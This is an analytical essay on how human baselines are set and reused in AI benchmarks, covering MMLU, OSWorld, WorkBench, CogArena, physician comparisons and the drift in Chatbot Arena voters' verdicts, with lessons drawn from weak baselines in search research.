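Putting every benchmark on one scale makes very different human scores look alike. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* plots eleven benchmarks against a single line for human performance, including MMLU, OSWorld, SuperGLUE with its mixed human score, and ImageNet with its largely one-person baseline. The chart has no error bars. Heights above the line aren't comparable either, because a perfect score would appear as 111% on MMLU but as 154% on a test where people got 65%.

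The text of the 2024 edition was more careful than much of the coverage. Stanford HAI summed up the evidence as "AI beats humans on some tasks, but not on all", and listed competition-level mathematics among the areas where AI still trailed. *Nature* headlined its report "AI now beats humans at basic tasks". Voronoi's graphic *Comparing AI vs. Human Performance in Technical Tasks*, headed "AI Models are Surpassing Human Performance", brought the following year's chart to a popular audience.

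The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell objected to the *Nature* headline in a blog post, *"AI now beats humans at basic tasks": Really?* Her main point is that a benchmark named after a general ability, such as reading comprehension, may not measure that ability. She gives four reasons why a high AI score can mislead:

- The test questions may have been in the training data.
- The system may rely on patterns from similar training questions without reasoning in a more general way.
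- It may use accidental cues. One skin-cancer classifier relied on rulers, which appeared more often in photographs of malignant tumours.
- A good score may not predict real-world performance as well for AI as it does for people.

All four concern the test or the AI system. Mitchell accepts that AI beats humans on many benchmarks and disputes only the conclusions people draw from that. For MMLU, even AI's lead over humans was unproven in 2024, because nobody had measured the expert score. Her criticism is therefore separate from the problem of shared baselines, and addressing one would not resolve the other.

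In the 2026 edition, Stanford HAI discusses the limits of benchmarks in more detail, including leaked test questions, scores that bunch near the maximum, invalid questions and non-standard prompting. It warns that its chart may not capture everything that matters in real use, and says it assumes companies' reported results are accurate. It also notes that changing the prompt moved MMLU scores by around 4% to 5%, many times Gemini Ultra's winning margin. But it doesn't discuss how the human scores were obtained. It calls them "established" and still lists MMLU among the benchmarks on which AI meets or exceeds human performance.

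Two other figures in that edition are easy to misread out of context. The chapter says that performance on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, rose from about 60% to close to 100% in a year. These are almost certainly percentages of the human baseline, because the same chapter gives scores of about 76% and 77% for two leading models from late 2025. The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (2026) reported that performance "jumped from 60 to nearly 100 percent", which sounds as if AI could fix nearly every problem in the test.

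The chapter also gives an error rate of 42% for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The chart behind that figure has the axis label "Precision@50", which normally means the share of the 50 most suspicious items that turned out to be faulty. If it means that here, the error rate for the whole benchmark could be far lower.

### What search research found about weak baselines

Researchers who build search engines had a related problem, though their baselines were other search systems rather than people. In a typical paper, they added a new technique to an existing system and reported better results. TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations, supplied shared collections of documents and queries, with judgments of which documents were relevant. It also kept the scores of the systems that originally took part, so researchers could check new results against a public record.

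In *Improvements That Don't Add Up*, Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues (2009) asked whether ten years of reported gains had added up to better search. They went through one leading conference's papers from 1998 to 2008 and another's from 2004 to 2008, collecting every before-and-after score on the main TREC collections. A companion paper, *Relative Significance is Insufficient*, puts the total at 108 papers. The usual measure was mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents are nearer the top of the results.

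A survey of published results on standard search tasks found no upward trend in scores. Many papers had used a baseline below the median of the original TREC entrants, and only a handful of results beat the best entrant. The free search system Terrier scored 0.248 on the 1998 collection, higher than all but four of the results published on it after Terrier came out in 2005. Most papers had reported real improvements, but over poor baselines. Scores did rise on one web search task, so the survey could detect progress where it existed.

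Armstrong and colleagues also found that the papers used 83 variants of 11 collections, which made the lack of progress hard to notice. In *Has Adhoc Retrieval Improved Since 1994?* (2009), they tested for progress more directly by running five public search systems on nine TREC collections from 1994 to 2005. They compared the original entries with these systems and found no overall improvement over the years.

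Lin (2018) quotes the survey's conclusion that there was "no evidence" of improvement in a decade or more. *Examining Additivity and Weak Baselines* (Kharazmi, Scholer and colleagues, 2016) argues that this goes too far. The survey's charts mixed short queries with long ones, and the best TREC scores usually came from systems that used the long ones. When Kharazmi and colleagues kept only the short queries, published results had beaten the best comparable TREC score more than once on every collection, and on some collections most results had beaten it. They agreed that weak baselines were common, and their experiments showed that a gain over a weak system poorly predicted a gain over a strong one.

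The warning seems to have had little effect. *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2019) covered 109 papers that used the 2004 collection. A third of them had a baseline below the median of the original entries, and only six beat the best original entry. The highest score was from 2009. Yang and colleagues then added five neural ranking models to a well-tuned older system, and only one produced a significant improvement.

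Part of this also applies to human baselines. In both cases, researchers reported a difference from a reference point, and few readers checked the reference point. A long run of positive results could therefore add up to much less progress than it suggested. Search researchers could have caught the problem by looking up the best earlier score, just as anyone citing MMLU's expert figure could have looked up its source.

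But the errors arise differently. In the search papers, researchers chose their own baselines and had a reason to choose weak ones, so the errors were separate but mostly favoured the new technique. Papers that use the same published human score all share its error, which may favour AI or count against it. A survey of many papers can expose weak baselines because they stand out beside stronger ones, but it can't expose an error in a human score that every paper repeats.

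In search, the absolute scores hardly moved, so the apparent progress itself was in doubt. On MMLU, however, a wrong human baseline affects only the claim about when, or whether, AI outperformed people. It can't explain why the best score rose from 48.9% in the original paper to 90.04% three years later. Leaked questions or better prompting might explain some of that rise, but those are problems with the AI scores.

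The search researchers could also check their baselines more easily, because they could run an old system on an old collection years later and get the result it would have given at the time. People change, so retesting them later may not reproduce their earlier results, and there was no original test of MMLU's experts to repeat.

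## What happens when the test changes but the human score does not?

Unlike MMLU's expert figure, OSWorld's human score comes from people who took the test. OSWorld gives an AI system a Linux computer and asks it to do everyday jobs, such as adding page numbers to a document or exporting a spreadsheet. XLANG Lab, a research group at the University of Hong Kong, released it in April 2024 and reported that people completed 72.36% of the tasks. The makers have since repaired much of the test, but developers still compare new models with the 2024 human score. That score is an outdated baseline, meaning one that stays in use after the test, the people or their standards have changed.

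### How OSWorld changed after people took it

The people were college students, who took a median of two minutes per task. Their score of 72.36% corresponds to 267 successes and 102 failures on 369 tasks.

XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (July 2025) reports that about ten people spent two months fixing some 300 reported faults in the OSWorld test. The best system at the time, CoACT-1, scored 60.76% on the repaired version, OSWorld-Verified, which the post describes as 84.4% of human capability. XLANG Lab calculated that percentage by dividing CoACT-1's score by the human score of "~72% from our original study". The post reports no new human test.

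In March 2026 OpenAI reported that its model GPT-5.4 scored 75.0% on OSWorld-Verified, "surpassing human performance at 72.4%". A footnote attributes the human score to the original OSWorld paper. The model was therefore tested on the repaired tasks, while the people had done the tasks before they were repaired.

GPT-5.4's lead was 2.6 points, or about ten of the 369 tasks. A change in how OpenAI ran the test could easily have produced it. In the same announcement, OpenAI raised the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex, from 64.7% to 74.0% because it had started giving the model screenshots at their original resolution. That one setting added 9.3 points and put the earlier model above the old human score too.

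### Which repairs would have helped people?

XLANG Lab says that its July 2025 update mostly changed the grading scripts and reworded tasks only when necessary, so that scores would stay comparable. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, inspected every task and found that the update had also changed most of the instructions. The two accounts are compatible if most of the rewordings were minor. Epoch AI adds that XLANG Lab has changed about 10% of the instructions since then.

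Epoch AI warns that fixing faults that made tasks needlessly hard or impossible gives "a spurious appearance of improved model capability". People might also do better on the repaired test than the students did in 2024. If so, the old human score is too low for the new test, and comparing AI with it exaggerates progress. But there were several kinds of repair, and some would have made little difference to people.

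| What the makers repaired | Example | Likely effect on a human score |
|---|---|---|
| Grading that rejected correct work | Two ways of double-spacing two paragraphs were right, but only one earned credit | Higher, if the same scripts graded people |
| Unclear instructions | "Fill all blank cells" could mean the whole sheet or one range | Higher |
| Websites that changed after release | A speed-test site removed the export button that a task relied on | Little change, because people took the test earlier |
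| Websites that blocked automated visitors | Shopping sites demanded proof that the visitor was human | Little change, because people can pass such checks |
| Instructions that allowed unintended shortcuts | The makers added limits such as "using only built-in features" | The same or lower |

Nobody can work out the net effect from what the makers published, because the original paper doesn't analyse why people failed. Epoch AI assumes they failed because of a mix of ambiguous instructions, low motivation and broken tasks. People can correctly guess what an ambiguous instruction means, so Epoch AI is wrong to infer from their 72% success rate that ambiguity affects at most 28% of tasks. The students' score is also a poor guide to how clear the current wording is, because they read the 2024 wording.

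The test is still changing. About 10% of tasks depend on live websites, by Epoch AI's count, and another 10% or so contain serious errors. Epoch AI also notes that the name "Verified" isn't widely used, so two scores labelled "OSWorld" may come from different versions. Testing people again would resolve most of these problems, and it needn't take long. At two minutes per task, one pass through all 369 tasks would take about 12 hours, although the slowest tasks would add to that.

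### What happened when an unchanged model took a corrected test

Researchers have measured how much corrections to another benchmark, WorkBench, raised a model's score. WorkBench is a set of 690 office tasks in a simulated workplace with a calendar, an inbox and customer records. In 2024 the best system, GPT-4, completed 43% of them. *WorkBench Revisited* (Styles and Miller, 2026) corrected the benchmark and ran GPT-4 on both versions under the same conditions. GPT-4 scored 49% on the old version and 57% on the new one. The model was the same in both runs, so the eight-point gain came from the test. Fuller designs for separating changes in the test from changes in AI include testing a frozen model on both versions as one part.

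The rise from the published 43% to 49% has a different cause, because both scores come from the old version of the test. Styles and Miller had replaced the software that connects a model to its tools. The old software extracted commands from the model's text, and many of the 2024 failures were formatting errors. The new software lets the model call tools directly, which probably explains most of the six-point rise.

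Together the two changes raised GPT-4's score by 14 points, from 43% to 57%. The best score on WorkBench rose from 43% in 2024 to 97.7% for Claude Fable 5 in 2026, so the changes alone account for about a quarter of that rise. On the corrected benchmark, the increase from 57% to 97.7% is about 70%, although Styles and Miller write that completion has "roughly doubled". That is still a large gain, but they warn that some of it may come from models having seen the public test questions during training.

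The corrections to WorkBench also show why people and models may not gain equally from the same repair. In ten tasks, the prompt showed line breaks in an email as "\n". A model that copied the text faithfully failed all ten. A person would probably have recognised the code and pressed the return key, so the repair would not have raised a human score. Another task was to move a meeting two hours later, which broke the prompt's rule that no meeting may end after 6 p.m. People who noticed the conflict and refused would have failed the task, just as careful models did.

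### When the old score changes the verdict

Suppose the repairs to OSWorld would have raised people's score by the same eight points that GPT-4 gained on WorkBench. The human baseline would then be 80.4%. GPT-5.4, at 75.0%, would be more than five points below it, and a model at 85% would still be above it. This is only an illustration, because the two benchmarks had different faults and GPT-4 isn't a person.

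Eight points is probably too generous. Repairing the grading can only raise a score on tasks that were failed, and people failed fewer tasks on OSWorld than GPT-4 did on WorkBench. GPT-4 failed 51% of the old WorkBench tasks, and the corrections recovered eight points, or about 16% of those failures. If the repairs to OSWorld recovered the same share of people's failures, the human score would rise by 4.3 points, to 76.7%.

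Evidence from other benchmarks suggests an adjustment of similar size. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Qian (2026) audited 150 attempts by AI agents that five benchmarks had marked as failures. The verdict was wrong in 15.3% of them, usually because the grader had rejected valid work and otherwise because the task was broken. If the same share of people's failures on OSWorld were misjudged, the human score would rise to 76.6%. The close agreement with the WorkBench calculation is partly luck, since both rates have wide margins of error and come from AI agents. People may also fail for different reasons. Still, half the first adjustment would be enough to cancel GPT-5.4's lead.

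Scores have since moved well above the disputed range. A copy of the official results in Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% in a single run dated 1 August. It lists the best agent system, which may combine a model with extra tools and software, at 90.2%. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) gives 83.4% for Claude Opus 5 on what it calls simply "OSWorld". The table compares these scores with the old human score and the illustrative one.

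| System | Score | Reported by | Against 72.4% | Against 80.4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoACT-1 | 60.8% | XLANG Lab | −11.6 | −19.6 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex (full-resolution images) | 74.0% | OpenAI | +1.6 | −6.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.0% | OpenAI | +2.6 | −5.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.4% | Dong | +11.0 | +3.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% | Yutori | +13.6 | +5.6 |
| Intelligence-Indeed Agent | 90.2% | Yutori | +17.8 | +9.8 |

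The choice of human baseline determines whether the AI scores of early 2026 beat the human score, but for later AI scores it changes only the date when AI passed people. With the illustrative baseline, AI passed people by 1 August 2026, at most five months after OpenAI's announcement. People would have to complete about half of the 102 tasks they failed in 2024 to overturn Claude Fable 5's lead, which is a lot to expect from repairs alone. If people fail the roughly 10% of tasks that still contain serious errors, their score can't go much above 90%. This limit is approximate because some of those errors make a task easier to pass.

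A larger change could come from testing different people. Epoch AI suspects that many of the slowest attempts in 2024 came from students learning programs they had never used, such as the image editor GIMP. Experienced users might score much higher than the students, with or without the repairs. The conclusion that AI has passed people on OSWorld therefore applies to people like those students.

The tools differed as well. Epoch AI found that about 15% of the tasks need only typed commands and that in another 30% a short program can replace much of the clicking, a shortcut few people would take. This matters less for Claude Fable 5's score of 86.0%, which is in a category without a separate channel for running code. It still matters somewhat, because Epoch AI saw a model install programming packages through the ordinary screen.

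Readers should also check which version of OSWorld a new score refers to. OpenAI reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra on OSWorld 2.0, a successor with much longer tasks. That is almost the same as the human score of 72.4% on the original OSWorld, but the two scores can't be meaningfully compared because they come from different tests.

### Human scores from other experiments

OSWorld's human score matched the test when its makers first published it, but a borrowed baseline may never have matched, because the people who set it took another study's version of the test. CogArena, a benchmark in which AI agents take psychology experiments through a web browser, uses borrowed baselines throughout its accuracy scoring. Fernandez and colleagues state that no human participants have completed their versions of the tasks.

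To compare an agent with the people in an original study, they calculate a z-score:

z = (x − μ) / σ

Here x is the agent's result, μ is the original participants' average and σ is their standard deviation, which measures how widely their results spread around that average. A z-score of 1 means the agent is one standard deviation above the average participant. Fernandez and colleagues then convert z into a score between 0 and 1 using the normal distribution, or bell curve. If human results follow that curve, the score is the share of people the agent would beat, so 0.5 means it did as well as the average participant.

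Suppose the original participants averaged 80% with a standard deviation of 10 points, and an agent gets 85%. Its z-score is 0.5 and its final score is 0.69. Now suppose people would average 90% on the new, easier version. The agent's z-score should be −0.5 and its final score 0.31. It has gone from beating 69% of people to beating 31%, although it gave the same answers.

The standard deviation can also mislead. If it were 5 points instead of 10 in the first case, the agent's final score would be 0.84. Part of the spread between people comes from chance, and chance matters more when each person answers fewer questions. A standard deviation from a long experiment may therefore be too small for a short one, even if the average is right.

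Fernandez and colleagues warn that the baseline for CogArena's picture-memory task is probably too low, because generated shapes replace the original photographs. The format changed too. In the original 2008 study by Brady and colleagues, people saw pairs of pictures and chose the one they remembered, whereas in CogArena the test-taker sees one picture at a time and judges whether it is old or new.

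Because no public data from the 2008 study exist, Fernandez and colleagues had to convert its results into a baseline for the new format. They used signal detection theory, which describes how well someone can separate old pictures from new ones with a single number, d′. If people choose correctly from pairs with probability p, the standard formula is

d′ = √2 × Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The expected share of old pictures that people correctly call old is then Φ(d′/2). In the easiest condition of the 2008 study, people chose correctly 92.5% of the time. That gives a d′ of about 2.04, so people should recognise about 85% of old pictures and wrongly call about 15% of new ones old. The conversion assumes that they are equally willing to answer "old" and "new", and nobody has tested people on the new task to check.

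In this case the agents fell short even of the low human baseline. No agent recognised earlier pictures better than chance in any of the 25 sessions with enough data. A more accurate baseline would be higher and leave the agents further behind, so correcting it would not change the conclusion.

Other baselines in CogArena have different weaknesses. For a test of remembering word pairs, only 29 of the original study's 116 participants had lists of the right length. The average of 29 people has a standard error of about 0.19 standard deviations (1/√29), so an agent as good as the average person could easily get 0.43 or 0.57 instead of 0.5. For two other measures, Fernandez and colleagues chose their own targets for how often people miss a response deadline, 2% in one task and 5% in another. They then switched off the deadlines for agents to avoid penalizing slow software. No agent could miss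 a deadline, so every agent automatically beat both targets.

Across the sessions with enough data, the four inexpensive models in the main test had an average accuracy of 0.345, compared with 0.159 for random key presses. Fernandez and colleagues decline to judge from this how agents compare with people on CogArena itself. They put more weight on whether agents show the same patterns as people, such as better accuracy when more of the dots on a screen move together. The direction of such an effect is more likely than its size to stay the same when the test changes.

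### Old physician scores for a new model

Borrowing an earlier human score is safer when the new system gets exactly the same questions as the earlier participants. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) took this approach in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, published in *Science*. They compared o1-preview, an OpenAI model from September 2024, with "hundreds of physicians" and found that it outperformed the physician baselines in all their experiments.

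Almost all of those physicians had taken part in earlier studies. Of the six experiments, only the one with emergency-room patients tested physicians again. The table shows four of the six, and the other two, on published diagnostic puzzles and on estimating the probability of a disease, also used earlier human results. The probability test alone accounts for 553 practitioners, from a study published in 2021.

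| Experiment | Physicians' results from | Model | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 teaching cases, share of answers with a perfect score | a 2024 study | 78 of 80 | 28 of 80 (senior), 16 of 72 (in training) |
| 5 cases on managing patients, median score | a 2025 study | 89% | 34% |
| 6 diagnostic cases, median score | a 2024 study | 97% | 74% |
| 76 emergency-room patients, right or very close diagnosis at arrival | new tests | 67.1% | 55.3% and 50.0% |

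The first version of *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) gives the case for reusing earlier human scores. It describes its main comparison as using "identical prior experiments that have historical human controls". The model got the same cases as the physicians, and the graders used the earlier studies' scoring rules. This is a much closer match than CogArena's, and it removes the largest problem with OSWorld's old score.

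Using the same scoring rules doesn't remove differences between graders. New graders marked the model's answers, while the physicians kept their marks from the earlier studies. If the new graders were more generous, the model's lead would look larger than it was. People's standards can also shift over time. Mixing the model's answers with the physicians' old ones and having the same graders mark them all would have dealt with both problems without testing any physician again.

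A critic who writes as allenlimd raised some of these points in a letter to *Science*. The introduction to the online copy, allenlimd's *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, also claims that the earlier physicians had worked on different cases, but the paper's methods show that this is wrong. The letter's objection to the scoring is stronger. In one question about managing a patient, the graders could award 19 points across 22 items and did not deduct points for unnecessary tests. A model that lists everything will therefore collect more points than a physician who lists only what seems important.

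Brodeur and colleagues conceded in the 2024 version that o1-preview's wordiness might have raised its scores. The published version no longer lists this as a limitation. The problem has little to do with the age of the human scores, because physicians tested today under the same rules would also lose points for short answers unless someone told them that longer lists earn more.

The size of each lead matters more than the age of the baseline. On the patient-management cases, the model scored more than two and a half times as high as physicians. Differences between graders are unlikely to explain a gap that large, although the scoring rules might explain a good part of it. On the six diagnostic cases, Brodeur and colleagues estimated a lead of 20.2 points, with a 95% interval from −0.4 to 40.9. That result would be inconclusive even if the old physician scores were a perfect baseline, because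 it rests on so few cases.

In the emergency-room experiment, two senior hospital physicians and the newer model o1 worked from the same patient records, and graders marked their diagnoses without knowing which were the model's. The model led the two physicians by 12 and 17 points when patients arrived. At admission, its leads were 3 and 12 points and no longer statistically significant. allenlimd compares these gaps with the 55-point gap on the management cases and concludes that old human scores exaggerate the model's advantage. That may be true, but this comparison can't establish it, because one experiment tested diagnosis and the other tested treatment decisions. To find out, new physicians would have to take the management cases.

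Other researchers were more impressed. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Aldo Faisal of Imperial College London calls the evaluation "exemplary" and praises its many physician baselines and its blinded comparisons on real cases. These come from different experiments: the comparisons with earlier studies included hundreds of physicians, while the blinded comparison on real patients included two.

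## Do people judge the same AI system differently as time passes?

Graders marked o1-preview's answers later than other graders had marked the physicians', and grading standards may have changed in between. The same doubt applies to any rating of AI that one study collects and a later study reuses. Checking whether standards have changed is hard because the systems usually change too. For example, users often complain that ChatGPT has got worse. Sometimes the underlying model has changed, but users whose expectations had risen would make the same complaint about an unchanged model.

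Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, separated the two possibilities using votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare language models. They found that absolute verdicts (whether an answer is good enough) on unchanged models became steadily harsher between May 2023 and August 2024. Relative verdicts (which of two answers is better) showed no trend in 2024, when people cast most of the votes.

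### How the votes work

A visitor to Chatbot Arena writes a prompt and gets answers from two models that the site chooses. The visitor votes for one answer, for a tie or for "both are bad", and sees the models' names only afterwards, so a model's reputation can't affect the vote.

The site's public log has about 1.8 million votes from this period. Chen and colleagues kept the 1,260,967 votes in which both models were frozen. A frozen model was either a dated version that a company offers as unchanging, such as gpt-4-0613, or a model with a single published set of weights. They dropped 23 names that could refer to a changing model.

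Their account of a vote has three parts: the quality of each answer as the voter perceives it, qₐ and q_b, and the quality r that an answer must reach for the voter to accept it. The voter chooses "both are bad" when

max(qₐ, q_b) < r

and otherwise prefers the better answer. Suppose a voter thinks two answers deserve 6 and 4 out of 10. If the threshold is 5, the first answer wins. If the threshold rises to 7, the vote becomes "both are bad", although the voter still thinks the first answer is better.

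Voters can judge the same two models "both are bad" more often over time because they raise their threshold for an acceptable answer, because they look more closely and notice more faults, or because the answers get worse for some outside reason, such as harder prompts. Chen and colleagues call voters pickier in either of the first two cases, but the votes don't show which of the two happened.

To hold the models fixed, the analysis gave each pair of models its own starting rate of "both are bad" votes and estimated one monthly change in that rate from votes on the same pair at different dates. The raw totals would have hidden this change because the models also improved. "Both are bad" made up 19.4% of all votes in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024, although a typical model from the last month would be expected to score about 78% against a typical model from the first, counting a tie as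 half a win.

### Harsher verdicts, same winners

Voters rejected both answers in 17.1% of all votes on frozen pairs. Within a given pair, that share rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month (standard error 0.18). The rise is also visible without a regression. Between May–October 2023 and February–August 2024, the share rose in all 14 pairs that had at least 50 votes in each period, going from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

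The extra "both are bad" votes replaced votes for a winner. The share of votes for a winner fell by 1.62 points a month, while the share of ties stayed level. When voters did pick a winner, they picked the stronger model about two-thirds of the time. In 2024 the estimated trend in that two-thirds share was 0.00 points a month. Over the whole period, the 95% interval allows that share to have moved by at most 1.9 points in either direction. In the same months, voters became about 14 points more likely to reject both answers.

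The evidence from 2023 is less consistent. The stronger model's share fell by as much as 9.4 points in the early months, when few votes had been cast on a small set of models, and from December it stayed 4 to 6 points below its starting level. The claim that relative verdicts are stable therefore depends on about seven months of data.

### Could something other than the voters explain it?

Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis on many subsets of the votes. The table shows the most informative results.

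| Possible cause | Votes compared | Rise in "both are bad", points a month |
|---|---|---|
| Harder prompts | Adjusted for language, code, mathematics and seven difficulty tags | 1.63 |
| | Easy, single-turn English prompts | 1.30 |
| | Prompts that recur often | 1.61 |
| Changed serving of the models | Dated OpenAI and Anthropic versions | 1.41 |
| | Models with published weights | 2.12 |
| | Models whose answers kept the same length | 1.16 |
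| Changed interface | Within periods between the 11 major changes | 2.61 |
| | Within periods between all 56 changes | 1.03 |
| Changed voters | Same voter over time | 1.90 |
| | Same voter, same pair of models | 2.30 |
| | First recorded votes, by month of arrival | 1.25 |

The most serious alternative explanation is that prompts got harder. The log has tags for each prompt but not its text, and a 2024 prompt may be harder than a 2023 prompt with the same tags. Recurring prompts are the closest thing to a fixed set of questions, but they received so few votes that the 95% interval runs from about −0.3 to 3.5 points a month.

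Chen and colleagues also calculated how much unmeasured features of prompts would have to matter to explain the whole trend, assuming they were as closely linked to the date as the measured features. If measured and unmeasured features together could explain 10% of the variation in votes, the trend would still be 0.98 points a month. It would reach zero only if they could explain 23%, about twelve times what the measured features explain. Prompts are therefore unlikely to account for the whole rise, but they could account for part of it.

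A company can also serve an unchanged model differently, for instance with new hidden instructions or a lower limit on answer length. Chen and colleagues checked 40 models for such changes by looking at answer length, and only eight passed their test for stability. Answers can also get worse without changing length. But seventeen of the eighteen most-judged models showed a significant rise in "both are bad" judgments, and it is unlikely that several companies degraded their frozen models at the same time.

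Changes to the voting page are a less likely explanation, since the rise continued in the periods between them. The dates of these changes come from the site's public code and may differ from the days when visitors saw them. In the last week of the log, daily votes rose from about 5,800 to 7,500 and "both are bad" votes jumped, for unexplained reasons. Without that week, the main estimate drops to 1.56 points a month.

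Individual voters became harsher over time, so the shift can't be explained only by new visitors being harder to please than early enthusiasts. The strictest comparison, which looks at the same voter judging the same pair, uses only 11,642 votes and has a standard error of 0.68. People who arrived later were also harsher from their first recorded vote. By August 2024, a newcomer was 11.6 points more likely to reject both answers from a given pair than a newcomer in May 2023.

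However, the log identifies voters by network address, so an office or household may count as one voter, and someone who returns on a different network may count as a newcomer. These comparisons also don't rule out harder prompts, because the same person may ask harder questions after a few months of using AI. Voters probably became pickier, but the data can't cleanly separate how much pickier they became from changes in what they asked.

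### Why people might become pickier

Chen and colleagues explain the rise with adaptation-level theory, which the psychologist Harry Helson set out in 1964. According to this theory, people judge things against a reference level formed from their past experience of similar things. As AI in general improves, the reference level rises, and an unchanged model seems worse.

The theory predicts that existing voters will become harsher and that newcomers will arrive with higher standards because they have used better AI elsewhere. It also predicts that using a better model one more time will make little difference. As predicted, Chatbot Arena voters were no harsher after a vote that included a stronger model.

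These findings fit the theory but don't prove it. Nobody recorded which other AI systems the voters had used. The average strength of the models on the site also rose in almost a straight line over time (its correlation with the date was 0.99), so any other influence that grew steadily would fit the findings equally well.

One such influence may be that bad answers became rarer. *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness* found that when clear symptoms became less common, people began to count milder ones as illness, although the effects were small. Voters who rarely see a terrible answer may likewise start to call a mediocre one bad. But rarity can also make people less willing to apply a label. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, a study of how people spot cancerous blood cells, explains that which effect occurs can depend on whether people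 learn after each judgment if they were right.

Expectations about a particular model affect judgments differently from standards for AI in general. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) gave each of 162 people one of six models and described it as better than it was, worse than it was, or accurately. Before using the model, people who read the flattering description rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 among those who read the unflattering one. After three tasks the gap had narrowed but not closed, although the description had no effect on the quality of the finished work.

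In that experiment, high expectations of a model raised its ratings. On Chatbot Arena, where voters didn't know which model they were judging, familiarity with better AI seems to have lowered ratings. When people know a model's name, their ratings of it could therefore rise or fall over time, depending on whether its reputation or the general standard for AI changes faster.

### Comparing approval rates a year apart

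Suppose visitors accept at least one answer from an old pair of models in 85% of votes, and a year later they accept at least one answer from a new pair in 80%. If the old pair were still on the site, its approval would have fallen too, and the new pair should be compared with that lower figure. Comparing it with the original 85% makes AI seem to have become five points worse.

How far it would have fallen depends on the estimate of the drift. Chen and colleagues give an annual rate of about 21 points, which is the monthly trend multiplied by twelve, but half of the votes came from pairs that voters judged over about two months or less. When Chen and colleagues estimated each month separately, "both are bad" was 17.8 points higher in August 2024 than in May 2023, well below the 26 points that the monthly trend implies for those fifteen months. "Both are bad" also rose more slowly among the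 few pairs with at least six months of votes.

| Estimate of the drift | Drift in a year | Old pair's approval after a year | New pair's real lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main trend (1.71 points a month) | 20.5 points | 64.5% | 15.5 points |
| Separate monthly estimates (17.8 points in 15 months) | 14.2 points | 70.8% | 9.2 points |
| Pairs judged over at least six months (1.10 points a month) | 13.2 points | 71.8% | 8.2 points |

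On any of these estimates, an apparent loss of five points was really a gain of at least eight. Rising standards hide progress when researchers compare a new system with an old approval rate. If people also become pickier about human writing, which Chatbot Arena didn't test, an old approval rate for answers written by people would hide progress in the same way, by setting the human baseline too high.

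The example subtracts the same number of points from every pair. That is a fair approximation here, because the monthly rise was about the same for the weakest third of pairs (1.63 points) as for the strongest (1.75). It can't hold for long, since no share can go above 100%. The log ends in August 2024, so nobody knows whether standards kept rising at that pace over the next two years, while models improved.

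Researchers can use frozen models to correct for the drift. Chen and colleagues tested this on the eighteen models with at least 10,000 votes over at least four months. For each model, they excluded every vote involving it and used the remaining votes on frozen pairs to estimate how much more common "both are bad" was in each month. They then subtracted each month's estimate from the verdicts on the excluded model and measured its trend again.

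The correction reduced the average trend from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. Over a year, that would shrink a false decline from about 17 points to about two. Seventeen of the eighteen models appeared to be getting worse before the correction, and only three did afterwards. Leaving each model out of its own correction matters because a real decline in that model would otherwise affect the correction and be partly hidden by it.

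The correction removes anything that affects all the models alike, including harder prompts, so it works even when nobody knows what caused the drift. Its success therefore doesn't show that voters are the cause. The uncorrected rate is sometimes more useful, for example if people now need more from AI and a company wants to know whether its customers are satisfied. Chen and colleagues recommend publishing both rates.

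### Why rankings suffer less, and when they still move

A ranking depends on which answer is better, which the threshold r does not affect. But a higher threshold removes some comparisons from the decisive votes. The stronger model's share of those votes stays the same only if it would have won the removed comparisons about as often as the remaining ones, which seems to have been the case in 2024.

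The gaps between models can still shrink, depending on how the ranking treats "both are bad" votes. Chen and colleagues count such a vote as half a win for each model. Suppose 64% of votes are decisive and the stronger model wins two-thirds of them. Its score is 0.64 × 0.667 + 0.36 × 0.5, or 60.7%, which is a lead of about 75 points on the Elo scale used in chess. If only 45% of votes are decisive a year later, the same calculation gives 57.5%, a lead of about 53 points. The stronger model still ranks first, but its lead has shrunk even though both models are the same as before.

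Rankings can also move when the task changes. In May 2025 the site, by then called LMArena, introduced an interface that let visitors continue a conversation with two new models after voting. These models usually received the previous winner's answer as context. LMArena (2025) reports that counting the later votes in these conversations lowered the scores of all the Gemini models and raised that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The site fixes the score of one old model at 1114 to keep the scale comparable, but the other models can still change places.

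A leaderboard's scores can give the wrong odds of one model beating another even when its ranking is stable. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) analysed 1.8 million votes from the site and found that votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as the models' scores implied. Correcting for this barely changed the order of the leaderboard. The correction matters most to a developer who wants to know how often a new version would beat the old one.

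Individual judgments about which of two answers is better are also much less reliable than the averages. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of answers again after three days and preferred the same answer in only 68% of 75 comparisons. They were more consistent when they had first called an answer much better (73.9%) than when they had called it slightly better (58.6%). But if people are equally inconsistent in every period, their inconsistency adds noise without creating a trend.

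### Other evidence of drift, and some against it

Researchers in speech synthesis have re-rated old systems for years, usually by mean opinion score, the average of listeners' ratings on a scale from 1 to 5. In *Back to the Future*, Le Maguer, King and Harte (2022) had listeners rate systems from a 2013 competition alongside modern ones. The old systems scored a full point lower than they had in 2013.

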